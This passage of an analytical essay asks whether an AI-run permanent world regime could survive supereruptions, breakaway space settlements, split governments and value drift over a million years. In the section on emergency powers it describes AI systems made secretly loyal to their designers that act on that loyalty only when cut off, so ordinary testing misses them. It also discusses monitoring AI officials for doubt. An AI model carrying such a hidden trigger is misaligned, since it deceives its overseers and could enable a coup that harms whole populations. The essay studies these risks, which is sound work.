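A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst would hit both Earth and Mars, because the planets are so close together compared with their distance from the star. Mars has almost no ozone layer to lose, though, so any settlement there would already have shielding.

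Settlement would also protect against failures on Earth that the regime hadn't foreseen, such as mishandling a supereruption or letting an insider aim an asteroid at the planet. This may be the better reason to settle, but nobody knows how likely such failures are.

A settlement on Mars would save the regime's goals and machines but not the people on Earth. If they all died, the regime would rule only the settlers, or nobody if the settlement held only machines.

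### What it would take

In a 2014 review, the philosopher Nick Beckstead divided interstellar settlement into steps. Someone has to want to do it, load everything a civilization needs onto a ship, accelerate the ship, keep it working on the way, slow it down and build a civilization at the destination. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away. At the speed of Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft leaving the solar system, the trip would take more than 70,000 years.

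Beckstead found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar settlement is impossible. This may be partly because only enthusiasts write about it at length, but he didn't think that could fully explain it. The most sceptical of the four people he interviewed was the novelist Charles Stross, who said that today's industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion people, ten times what Stross had guessed in 2010. Even Stross thought we would probably settle the stars if we developed advanced AI and robots. Machines don't need gravity or a habitable planet, and they can wait out a journey longer than a human life.

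But the machines would have to keep working for hundreds or thousands of years, and the physicist Geoffrey Landis told Beckstead that nobody has shown this can be done. Dust is another problem, because hitting a one-milligram grain at a tenth of the speed of light would release as much energy as 100 kg of TNT.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a much larger project, sending probes to every galaxy that humans could ever reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg set an upper limit of 500 tonnes for the replicator's mass, based on a 1980 design that needed 500 years to copy itself. They considered 30 grams plausible in the future, because a one-gram acorn can already build a tree that makes more acorns. The probes would travel at 50 to 99% of the speed of light, depending on the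 type of rocket used to slow them down on arrival.

The energy would come from mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, built from material taken from Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material and launch more collectors. Since each batch would power the next, they would take the whole planet apart in about 31 years. Launching the 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes would then take six hours of the Sun's output with 30-gram replicators, or 11,400 years of it with 500-tonne replicators.

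A regime that wanted only a backup could do far less, such as sending one 500-tonne factory to Proxima at a tenth of the speed of light. With a fusion rocket as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the ship and its fuel for slowing down would have a mass of about 1,600 tonnes. Its kinetic energy would be about 7 × 10²⁰ joules, somewhat more than the world now uses in a year. The trip would take 42 years. A rich world government could probably supply that much energy, but nobody has built the rocket or the factory, and a factory that needed replacement chips from Earth would be useless as a backup.

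### How long a message takes

No signal can travel faster than light, so distance limits how closely a central government can control a settlement.

| Distance | Signal one way | Question and answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | About 200,000 years |

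A government on Earth could manage most matters on Mars, much as European governments once ran colonies by telegraph. It couldn't stop a fight there while it was happening, but it could hear of one within the hour and send new orders. At Proxima, officials would have to settle almost every question themselves. Two settlements on opposite sides of the galaxy could exchange a question and an answer only five times in a million years.

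Even a distant settlement would have to delay installing software updates, because a warning sent an hour after a faulty update would also arrive an hour after the update did.

### The argument that distance is harmless

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could spread through the galaxy and keep the same goals everywhere. Each expedition would carry an exact copy of those goals, and error correction would keep the copy intact on the way. Settlements might develop different methods over time, but the regime could agree in advance on a procedure for settling differences when settlements met. If the regime only needed to survive the end of the Earth, it could stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive.

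This fits awkwardly with their preference for a central source to interpret complicated goals. They recommend one only as far as communication allows, and communication between stars would be so slow that every settlement would need its own interpreters. These would decide cases for years without hearing from the others. A procedure agreed in advance would help only if the settlements still interpreted it the same way.

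An interview published by 80,000 Hours includes a similar point about humanity as a whole. People will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all their descendants. Finnveden and colleagues count the permanent loss of coordination through settlement as a form of lock-in. A regime that settled other planets to make itself permanent could therefore cause an irreversible division.

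Carl Shulman, one of the three, had discussed on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), whether faithful settlers would lose out to faster ones. He imagined two civilizations that start expanding at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand. The Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they waited to create happy lives until they had claimed everything within reach. Their probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these might take up only a billionth of the storage and slow the probes by a trillionth. Over 100,000 light-years, a probe would fall behind by about a million kilometres, which light covers in about three seconds.

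Shulman argues that the race to settle space can't go on forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. A tiny disadvantage therefore need not decide the race, as it would if the race were endless. His argument supports the claim that keeping fixed goals puts a settler at almost no disadvantage, provided the settler can postpone acting on them. A regime that had to police human settlers from the start couldn't postpone that work, though it could send machines first and people later.

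### Selection among settlers

The economist Robin Hanson had reached a gloomier conclusion. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of settlement in which each colony grows for a while, launches "seeds" towards other stars and leaves the next colonies to do the same. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony can afford to launch, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive. Each colony then has, on average,

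*G* = *N*/*A*

successors. If *G* is above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonies can launch sooner or send their seeds further and still keep up their numbers. Those colonies pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *G* falls to 1. If a colony could afford a million seeds, for example, the front would speed up until only one in a million survived.

Any colony that spent resources on anything besides expansion would fall behind the frontier. Over many generations, selection would favour settlers who cared only about settling, whatever goals the founders had.

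The model depends on conditions that a regime would try to prevent. The settlers' values must vary or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on them, and nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars. Selection couldn't favor some values over others if all settlers had exact copies of the same goals. Hanson didn't claim that his assumptions were the only reasonable ones, and he wrote in a later essay (Hanson 2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. In a comment on Shulman's post, he agreed that patient settlers could compete at first and use their resources later, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

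Evolutionary pressure also depends on the number of generations. If settlers crossed the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years, they would need 10,000 generations, which would give selection time to act on even a rare copying fault. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would instead fly directly to distant targets, so nearly every star could be settled within two or three generations. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) gives this difference as a reason to expect less evolutionary pressure than in Hanson's model.

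A group that left without permission would be a more immediate problem. Finnveden and colleagues say the regime may have to stop unauthorised space travel, because people beyond its reach could build their own civilization until it became a threat. Whether the regime could catch them may depend on whether it can travel faster than they do. In a mailing-list message, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch people who slip ahead of the wave of settlement rise roughly exponentially with their lead, because everyone at the front is already moving at the fastest sustainable speed. Sandberg considers groups that can still go faster, and concludes that the one with more resources can reach every target first. For example, if rebels left for Proxima at 1% of the speed of light, they would arrive after 420 years. A regime whose ships travel at 10% could leave up to 378 years later and still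 arrive first, if it knew where the rebels were going.

Finnveden and colleagues think escapes would probably stop being dangerous once the regime controlled all the resources within reach. To control them, it would have to found a very large number of settlements, any of which might break away.

### Conflict between worlds

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling the solar system would make catastrophe more likely. Settled worlds would grow apart in culture, politics and eventually biology, with no common government to restrain them, and the technology for moving asteroids would give them a terrible weapon. Phil Torres argued in 2018 that wider settlement would also be dangerous, because no government could keep order over such distances, so civilizations would fear each other and have reasons to attack first. *Space colonization remains the only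 long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed and warns that taking it seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

Deudney and Torres mostly consider worlds whose people want different things. Settlements run by exact copies of one loyal AI might never become rivals. But the two writers' arguments describe what could happen if one settlement broke away. Deudney's concern seems most serious for Mars, which is close enough for a settlement there to attack the Earth within months.

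The astrobiologist Charles Cockell gives a reason to think that people in a settlement would find it hard to rebel. On Mars, machines would have to produce the air. Whoever controlled them could threaten everyone's life, and people couldn't flee because they couldn't breathe outside. Cockell worries about this because he wants free societies in space. For a regime, this dependence on machines would make a popular revolt less likely and a revolt by the local administration more dangerous. A governor, or an AI system with altered goals, could take over the air supply and control the whole settlement without winning anyone's support.

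Whether the regime could retake the settlement depends on whether attack or defence is easier. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever first claimed them could keep them indefinitely. That would protect loyal settlements from rebels, but it would also make every breakaway permanent, because the regime couldn't retake a rebel settlement.

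One reason to expect strong defences, according to Sandberg, is that defenders could destroy a system's resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. He notes that this fails if the invader has other goals. It wouldn't deter an enemy that wanted only to destroy a settlement. A one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 100 megatons of TNT, twice the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A rebel settlement at Proxima could send thousands of them, which would reach the Solar System in 42 years.

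### Weighing backups against breakaways

An invented example shows how adding settlements lowers one risk and raises the other. Suppose that in some period each settlement, counting the Earth as one, has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of breaking away, and that these events are all independent. With *n* settlements, the chance that all are destroyed is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that at least one breaks away is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

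| Settlements | All destroyed | At least one breaks away | Regime ends, if breakaways can't harm the rest | Regime ends, if any breakaway destroys the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.13% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 10% | About 1 in 4 billion | About 10% |

If a settlement that breaks away can't hurt the others, the regime ends only when every settlement has been destroyed or has broken away, and more settlements are always better. If a breakaway always destroys the rest, two or three settlements are about equally good, and ten are almost as bad as one. If a breakaway has a 1% chance of bringing down the rest, the best number is five.

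These figures cover a single period, and a million years might contain many. The regime could rebuild a destroyed settlement, but it might never recover one that had broken away behind strong defences. If each settlement had a 1% chance of breaking away per period, it would have a 37% chance of still being loyal after 100 periods. A regime that started with ten settlements and founded no more would then have a 99% chance of keeping at least one. After 500 periods, that chance would be about 6%. The regime would have to keep founding settlements to replace the ones it lost.

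The case for settlement is weaker with more realistic figures for impacts. If very large impacts carry a 1 in 2,000 risk over a million years, and any breakaway would end the regime, then settling other planets to escape impacts makes sense only if the total risk of a breakaway stays below 1 in 2,000, or about 1 in 2 billion a year. The possibility of unforeseen failures on Earth would justify accepting more risk, but the regime would have to guess how much.

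The assumption of independence could be wrong for both risks. A war between Mars and the Earth could damage both, and a supernova close enough to threaten the Earth would also be close to Proxima. Breakaways would be even less independent if every settlement ran the same AI. A shared flaw might cause no rebellions for 100,000 years and then make every settlement rebel in the same century. In the extreme case, the chance of any breakaway would stay at 1% however many settlements there were, but each breakaway would include every settlement.

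A settlement can also stop taking orders without changing its goals. If a constitution defines the regime, a settlement at Proxima that enforces that constitution on its own is still part of the regime, even with no central government. If the constitution required only that decisions be democratic, Earth and Proxima could even pass quite different laws.

A regime built around one person's rule would fare worse. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. A dictator who sent an emulation of himself to govern Proxima would create someone with the same ambitions and a separate army. The two could become enemies even if neither one's values changed.

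## Could a disaster the regime survives still lead to its overthrow?

A regime could survive a disaster and still lose power because of it, though probably not in the ways that past governments did. If its AI systems stayed loyal, automation would remove most of the usual causes of regime change after a disaster. The greater dangers are that cut-off regions might each claim to be the government, or that the AI systems' goals might change as they adapted to the conditions the disaster left behind.

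### The old routes under automation

Eruptions, droughts and epidemics hurt past governments by depriving them of revenue, soldiers, legitimacy, a clear successor or their lead over rivals. An AI-run state would depend much less on the harvest, because machines need electricity and spare parts instead of wages. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists bad weather and shortages among the things that upset societies, and thinks advanced technology could make such upsets extremely rare. He is thinking partly of "digital people", simulated minds that would need very few resources. A state that had lost its chip factories would still weaken as its machines wore out, but that would take years.

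Automated soldiers also can't mutiny over pay. Finnveden and colleagues divide past rebellions into those that the regime's essential supporters joined or allowed, and those that succeeded despite their opposition. Loyal AI systems would rule out the first kind, and overwhelming force would defeat the second. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, a researcher on AI and coups, extends the point to civilians. He says Ghana needed the cooperation of other parts of society to function well, but sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace them.

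Automation would protect the regime from its soldiers, but it would also make it easier for the people who design or direct its AI systems to stage a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders who replaced human staff with AI systems loyal only to them wouldn't need to win over any human supporters. It also warns that the people who build military AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves.

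A regime that automated only its surveillance would gain much less. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Jie Lian argues that rulers still rely on people to act on what surveillance detects, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. A disaster that destroyed most of a regime's robots could leave it dependent on human police again, and those police might be hungry.

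Legitimacy would matter only if the regime needed people's consent. Caplan doubts that consent mattered much even in the twentieth century. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. On this view, a famine threatens a regime mainly by changing its leaders' minds.

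That is why Caplan focuses on succession. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided its collapse under Gorbachev if the Politburo had considered only hard-line candidates. An AI ruler would make such selection unnecessary, since its successor could be an exact copy. 80,000 Hours blames the fall of past totalitarian regimes on external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem, and doesn't list natural disasters as a cause. It agrees that AI could solve the succession problem, and thinks it could remove the other two causes as well.

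A world regime would also have no rivals that had suffered less damage and were waiting to attack. Caplan thinks rivals weakened regimes in peacetime too, because party officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A country could hide this by isolating itself, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours to fall behind. It could even stagnate safely, and Caplan notes that a rule against all change is easier to follow than one against only dangerous changes.

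Caplan sees secession as a danger because each new independent country might liberalise and make the others look bad. A disaster could turn parts of the regime's territory into such countries. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He suggests that this competition might end if one society gained a huge technological lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the available territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. A disaster that destroyed factories and AI systems could shrink a lead that had looked permanent.

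All these arguments assume loyal AI systems, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment problem doesn't yet have a solution.

### Losing sight of a region

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the regime could use surveillance to stop rebellions before they grow. At the extreme, it could assign one loyal AI system to watch each person, though they think much less would be enough. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching all 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. Finnveden and colleagues expect this cost to fall a lot, since computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade.

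Electricity might limit surveillance after a disaster. Those eight chips draw about 3.2 kilowatts, while growing enough bacteria to feed one person takes about half a kilowatt. On 2022 hardware, the regime would use about six times as much power to watch a person as to feed one. More efficient chips could reverse that, but a regime short of power would still have to decide how much to use for surveillance while people were hungry.

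Surveillance could also become less accurate when the regime needed it most. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. They add that such systems learn from past behaviour and fail when people behave differently. After a supereruption, nearly everyone would be moving house, hoarding food and gathering in crowds. If accuracy fell to 90%, the system would flag about 100,000 innocent people.

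Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that better AI can't remove this problem seems too strong for a state with AGI. Their arithmetic holds for any fixed error rate, but quick follow-up checks would lower the rate. Ten thousand AI investigators could look into 10,000 alarms in a day. Today's governments can't do that, and their record suggests that force matters more than detection. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, cameras didn't stop Iranians from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by killing people, perhaps more than 30,000.

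Rebels would gain time wherever the regime had lost both its sensors and its forces. Finnveden and colleagues expect any serious plot to need many suspicious actions in a row, which gives a watchful regime many chances to stop it. In a region without working sensors for three years, rebels could take every step unseen. They would then face forces returning from elsewhere, which might still be overwhelming. If loyal machines outnumbered possible rebels by 1,000 to one, a disaster could destroy 99% of the machines and the rest would still outnumber the rebels by ten to one.

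Those odds would change if rebels captured a site that stored a copy of the AI. They could try to retrain it and, if they succeeded, make as many soldiers and engineers as their power supply allowed. So during a disaster, the regime would also have to guard the spare copies it keeps to survive one.

### Emergency powers

A regime that expected to lose contact with some regions would have to decide in advance who could act there without orders. Nuclear states already face this problem. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander may open the letter only after concluding that this has happened, and no commander has ever had to open one.

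A local AI system would have difficulty deciding how long to wait before taking over. Waiting until it was certain the central government was gone could leave its region without a government during the worst weeks of the disaster, but taking over as soon as messages stopped could create a second government when only a cable had broken.

Taking the powers back can be harder than granting them. China's Tang emperors gave frontier generals control over troops and taxes, and in 755 one of those generals, An Lushan, rebelled. The dynasty survived, but afterwards several governors kept their own armies and revenue and passed their posts to their sons. Another military governor overthrew the dynasty in 907.

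Software engineers limit delegated authority with a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. A regime could let a regional commander govern alone for 90 days at a time. A loyal AI commander would stand down when the lease expired, even if no message could reach it, whereas a human commander might not. But if the region was still cut off after 90 days, it would lose its only lawful government during the disaster. Longer leases would reduce this risk but give each region more time to develop its own policies and interpretations.

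Emergency powers could also help someone who had planned a coup years earlier. The designer of a secretly loyal AI system could make it act on that loyalty only when it lost contact with the centre. Testers might miss this unless they tested the system in long isolation as well as in ordinary work.

### Two governments with one constitution

A backup site is useful only if it can restore the whole regime, so it needs the AI's weights, the founding goals and the codes that command the army. If two such sites lost contact, each would have everything it needed to govern the world.

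Database engineers call this a split brain. Suppose five computers hold the same records, and a broken cable separates two of them from the other three. Neither group can detect whether the other has been destroyed or is only out of reach. If both keep accepting changes, their records will conflict.

The usual solution is a majority rule. No change counts until more than half of the original five computers have accepted it, so the group of three can continue and the group of two has to stop. The rule works because two majorities of the same membership always overlap. With *n* members, a majority needs at least

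*q* = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two majorities with no member in common would need 2*q* members, which is more than *n*. Any two majorities therefore share at least one computer, and that computer won't accept two conflicting changes.

The drawback is that everything stops if most of the members are lost. etcd is a database that works this way, and its manual, *Disaster recovery*, says that *N* members can tolerate up to (*N* − 1)/2 permanent losses. Beyond that, the database can't accept updates. Gardener's *Recovery from Quorum Loss* adds that a database recovers by itself if the missing members were only cut off and later reconnect. If they are permanently lost, someone has to intervene.

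The next table applies the rule to a regime's sites, assuming that a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. The 10% is invented.

| Sites | Majority needed | Losses the rule can tolerate | Chance that most sites are lost | Chance that all are lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.86% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.09% | 1 in a billion |

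A regime with five sites is about 850 times more likely to lose most of them than all of them. If each of 59 supereruptions carried the same risk, the chance of losing most sites at least once in a million years would be about 40% with five sites and about 5% with nine. A shared fault, such as the same weakness in every power supply, would raise both figures.

Slow losses are easier to handle. While a majority survives, it can vote to remove a destroyed site from the membership, which lowers the number needed for the next decision. Nine sites could shrink to three if they were lost one at a time and the survivors voted after each loss. A disaster that destroyed five of the nine in the same month would be more dangerous, because the remaining four would not be a majority.

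GitHub, a company that stores software projects, found that a majority vote doesn't prevent every kind of split. Engineers replacing faulty optical equipment broke the connection to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds (InfoQ, 2018). GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that the software managing its databases then held a vote, in which machines on the West Coast and in a separate East Coast cloud service formed a majority and moved control to the West Coast. But the main data centre had already accepted some changes that it hadn't copied to the West Coast, so when the connection returned, each coast had records that the other lacked. BYU's summary of the case, also titled *October 21 post-incident analysis*, puts the disruption at 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break.

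GitHub's system needed a majority to choose where new records should go, but not to approve each change. A regime could make the same mistake by requiring a vote on who governs while letting local officials issue orders without one. Engineers can eventually reconcile two sets of records, but a regime couldn't reverse one region's executions of people whom another region had pardoned.

A regime that had lost most of its sites would need a way to restart. OKD's *etcd disaster recovery* explains how to rebuild a database from a single surviving machine. In a three-machine system, the operator must first shut down the database on the other two, so that two versions of it don't end up operating independently. This is easy in a data centre, but after a supereruption, survivors might be unable to shut down a site that had stopped responding, or to learn whether anything there was still running.

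If any isolated site could restart the regime, several might do so at once, but if none could, the regime might have working computers and no lawful government. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that a database whose parts can't communicate can't guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that all the answers agree. Better software wouldn't remove this tradeoff, but better communications, such as radio links that don't depend on cables, would make it arise less often.

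A split wouldn't necessarily end the regime. Two governments that enforced the same goals could each rule part of the world for 50 years and then reunite. They could settle their differences by rules agreed in advance, as Finnveden and colleagues propose for space settlements. But the goals would have to be clear enough for both governments to apply them in the same way. If the goals were complicated, the governments might need a central interpreter, and a disaster could cut one of them off from it just when the hardest cases arose.

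### Learning a changed world

Caplan's chapter opens its discussion of stable rule with a passage from Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall: it is conquered, its misrule provokes a revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or it loses its confidence and willingness to govern. In the passage, the rulers' own attitude is the deciding factor, and the equivalent danger for an AI-run regime is value drift.

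Finnveden and colleagues think value drift would be easiest to prevent in a society that had stopped changing, because its AI systems would have little to learn. After a disaster, farms, maps, trade and laws might all need replacing within months, and the systems would have to learn how the new world worked. If an AI system's values are spread through its habits of thought, as they seem to be in people, learning new habits could change the values too.

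A disaster could change concepts as well as habits. A goal such as "protect private property" depends on what counts as property. If ash has buried the land, the owners are dead and refugees are farming what remains, the old concept may not determine who owns what. Finnveden and colleagues call this an especially difficult kind of drift, because it is unclear what happens to a goal when the concepts that define it change.

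They propose three tests for drift. The regime can check whether a system's new aims plainly contradict its recorded goals. It can give a fair summary of the new reasoning to a copy that hasn't learned the new facts, and ask whether the system has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. It can also give several fresh copies the same information in different orders and see whether they reach the same verdict.

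These tests would work less well after a disaster. A copy that knew only the world before the disaster might reject a sensible response, such as emptying a whole country, because it seemed outrageous. If the testers taught the copy enough to judge fairly, it might drift in the same way. When the tests give no clear answer, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is suboptimal but not catastrophic. That is good advice in ordinary times, but after a supereruption there may be no such option. For example, if a constitution guarantees food for everyone and there is only enough for half, every choice breaks it.

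The regime could rehearse for disasters by testing its AI systems in simulated crises, as Finnveden and colleagues recommend, with extra tests for situations where a mistake would matter most. They admit that testers can't easily simulate very long experiences, which would include a 15-year winter. The regime could at least settle predictable dilemmas beforehand, such as who eats first and which laws the government may suspend.

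A regime might deliberately change its goal, dropping a promise if that were the only way to survive and perhaps calling the change temporary. The Chinese Communist Party offers a partial precedent. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping greatly reduced the role of Maoist ideology and moved towards free markets, and the party kept power. Whether the regime changed depends on whether its ruling goal was Maoism or the party's own rule. An AI system whose instructions listed both the founding ideology and the regime's survival would have to decide which came first, and a disaster would be a likely time for them to conflict.

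Banning new research would make it harder for a regime to recover from a disaster. A government that had done so to protect its values might need new crops, new medicines or new ways to filter ash within a year, even though its AI systems might not have invented anything for 200,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues describe how research could continue under supervision, with AI copies that had spent less time on a problem approving every new design. This would preserve the ability to invent, but the approvals would slow the work in an emergency.

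Repressive governments also tend to see disasters coming too late. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states can still deal well with dangers they take seriously. Stalin made nuclear weapons his overriding priority and got them remarkably fast. AI officials wouldn't fear prison, but Finnveden and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems for thoughts that show doubt about the regime's principles, and a regime might reset any system that had them. A system that warned that a plan would fail could be mistaken for one that doubted the regime's principles, so this safeguard could silence useful warnings.

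### Would the ruled evolve?

An evolutionary psychologist raised a different objection in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A million years is about 37,000 human generations. The psychologist argued that people evolve as long as they reproduce, and that any inherited trait that helped them resist or exploit their rulers would spread. Human rulers would evolve too, so a dynasty's values would drift even if nobody overthrew it.

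A million years is certainly enough time for a genetic change to spread through the whole population. A variant that gives its carriers an advantage of *s* takes roughly (2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations to spread from one person through a population of *N*. With an advantage of 1% and 8.2 billion people, that is about 4,700 generations, or 127,000 years. A disaster that killed most people could speed up the change. If the survivors came mainly from remote places that the regime watched least, their descendants might inherit whatever had helped the survivors live without it, and their customs would change much sooner than their genes.

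Forum members replied that the regime could engineer people to be docile, control who had children, or end ageing so that generations stopped replacing one another. They also suggested that surveillance might improve faster than people evolved. One member pointed out that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell can in effect rebel by becoming cancerous. Another suggested that AI might change so quickly that human evolution would be irrelevant to it.

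The psychologist argued that an AI whose values and priorities never changed would be brittle, and that the people it oppressed would eventually find its weaknesses. If the AI adapted as fast as they did, its goals would change too, and the regime would no longer be permanent.

An AI regime might not have to choose between adapting to a disaster and keeping its goals, because it could change only its tactics. A chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. But this requires goals to be separable from everything else a system learns, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they may not be. Evolution also wouldn't automatically favour rebels. If the regime killed them before they had children, it would select for obedience, at least until a disaster weakened its control.

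The psychologist also asked why a powerful AI would keep people to exploit when machines could do their work better. It might let them die out instead. The regime would then end because it had no one left to rule, so the argument matters mainly for regimes whose goals require people, such as those that exist to govern them.

Karnofsky is unsure about lock-in for other reasons. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and thinks the future might instead bring endless military competition or deliberately protected freedom. But he also offers an argument that lock-in becomes more likely with time, because societies without it keep getting new chances to adopt it, and a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent.

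That argument assumes a society can enter lock-in but never leave, but a disaster could let it leave. If each of 59 supereruptions had a 1% chance of ending the regime, whether through a split, a coup, a revolt or a change of goals, the regime's chance of lasting a million years would be about 55%. If each eruption had a 5% chance of ending it, its chance of lasting that long would be about 5%. People who escaped might not stay free for long, since whoever took over could use the same AI systems to try to make their own rule permanent.
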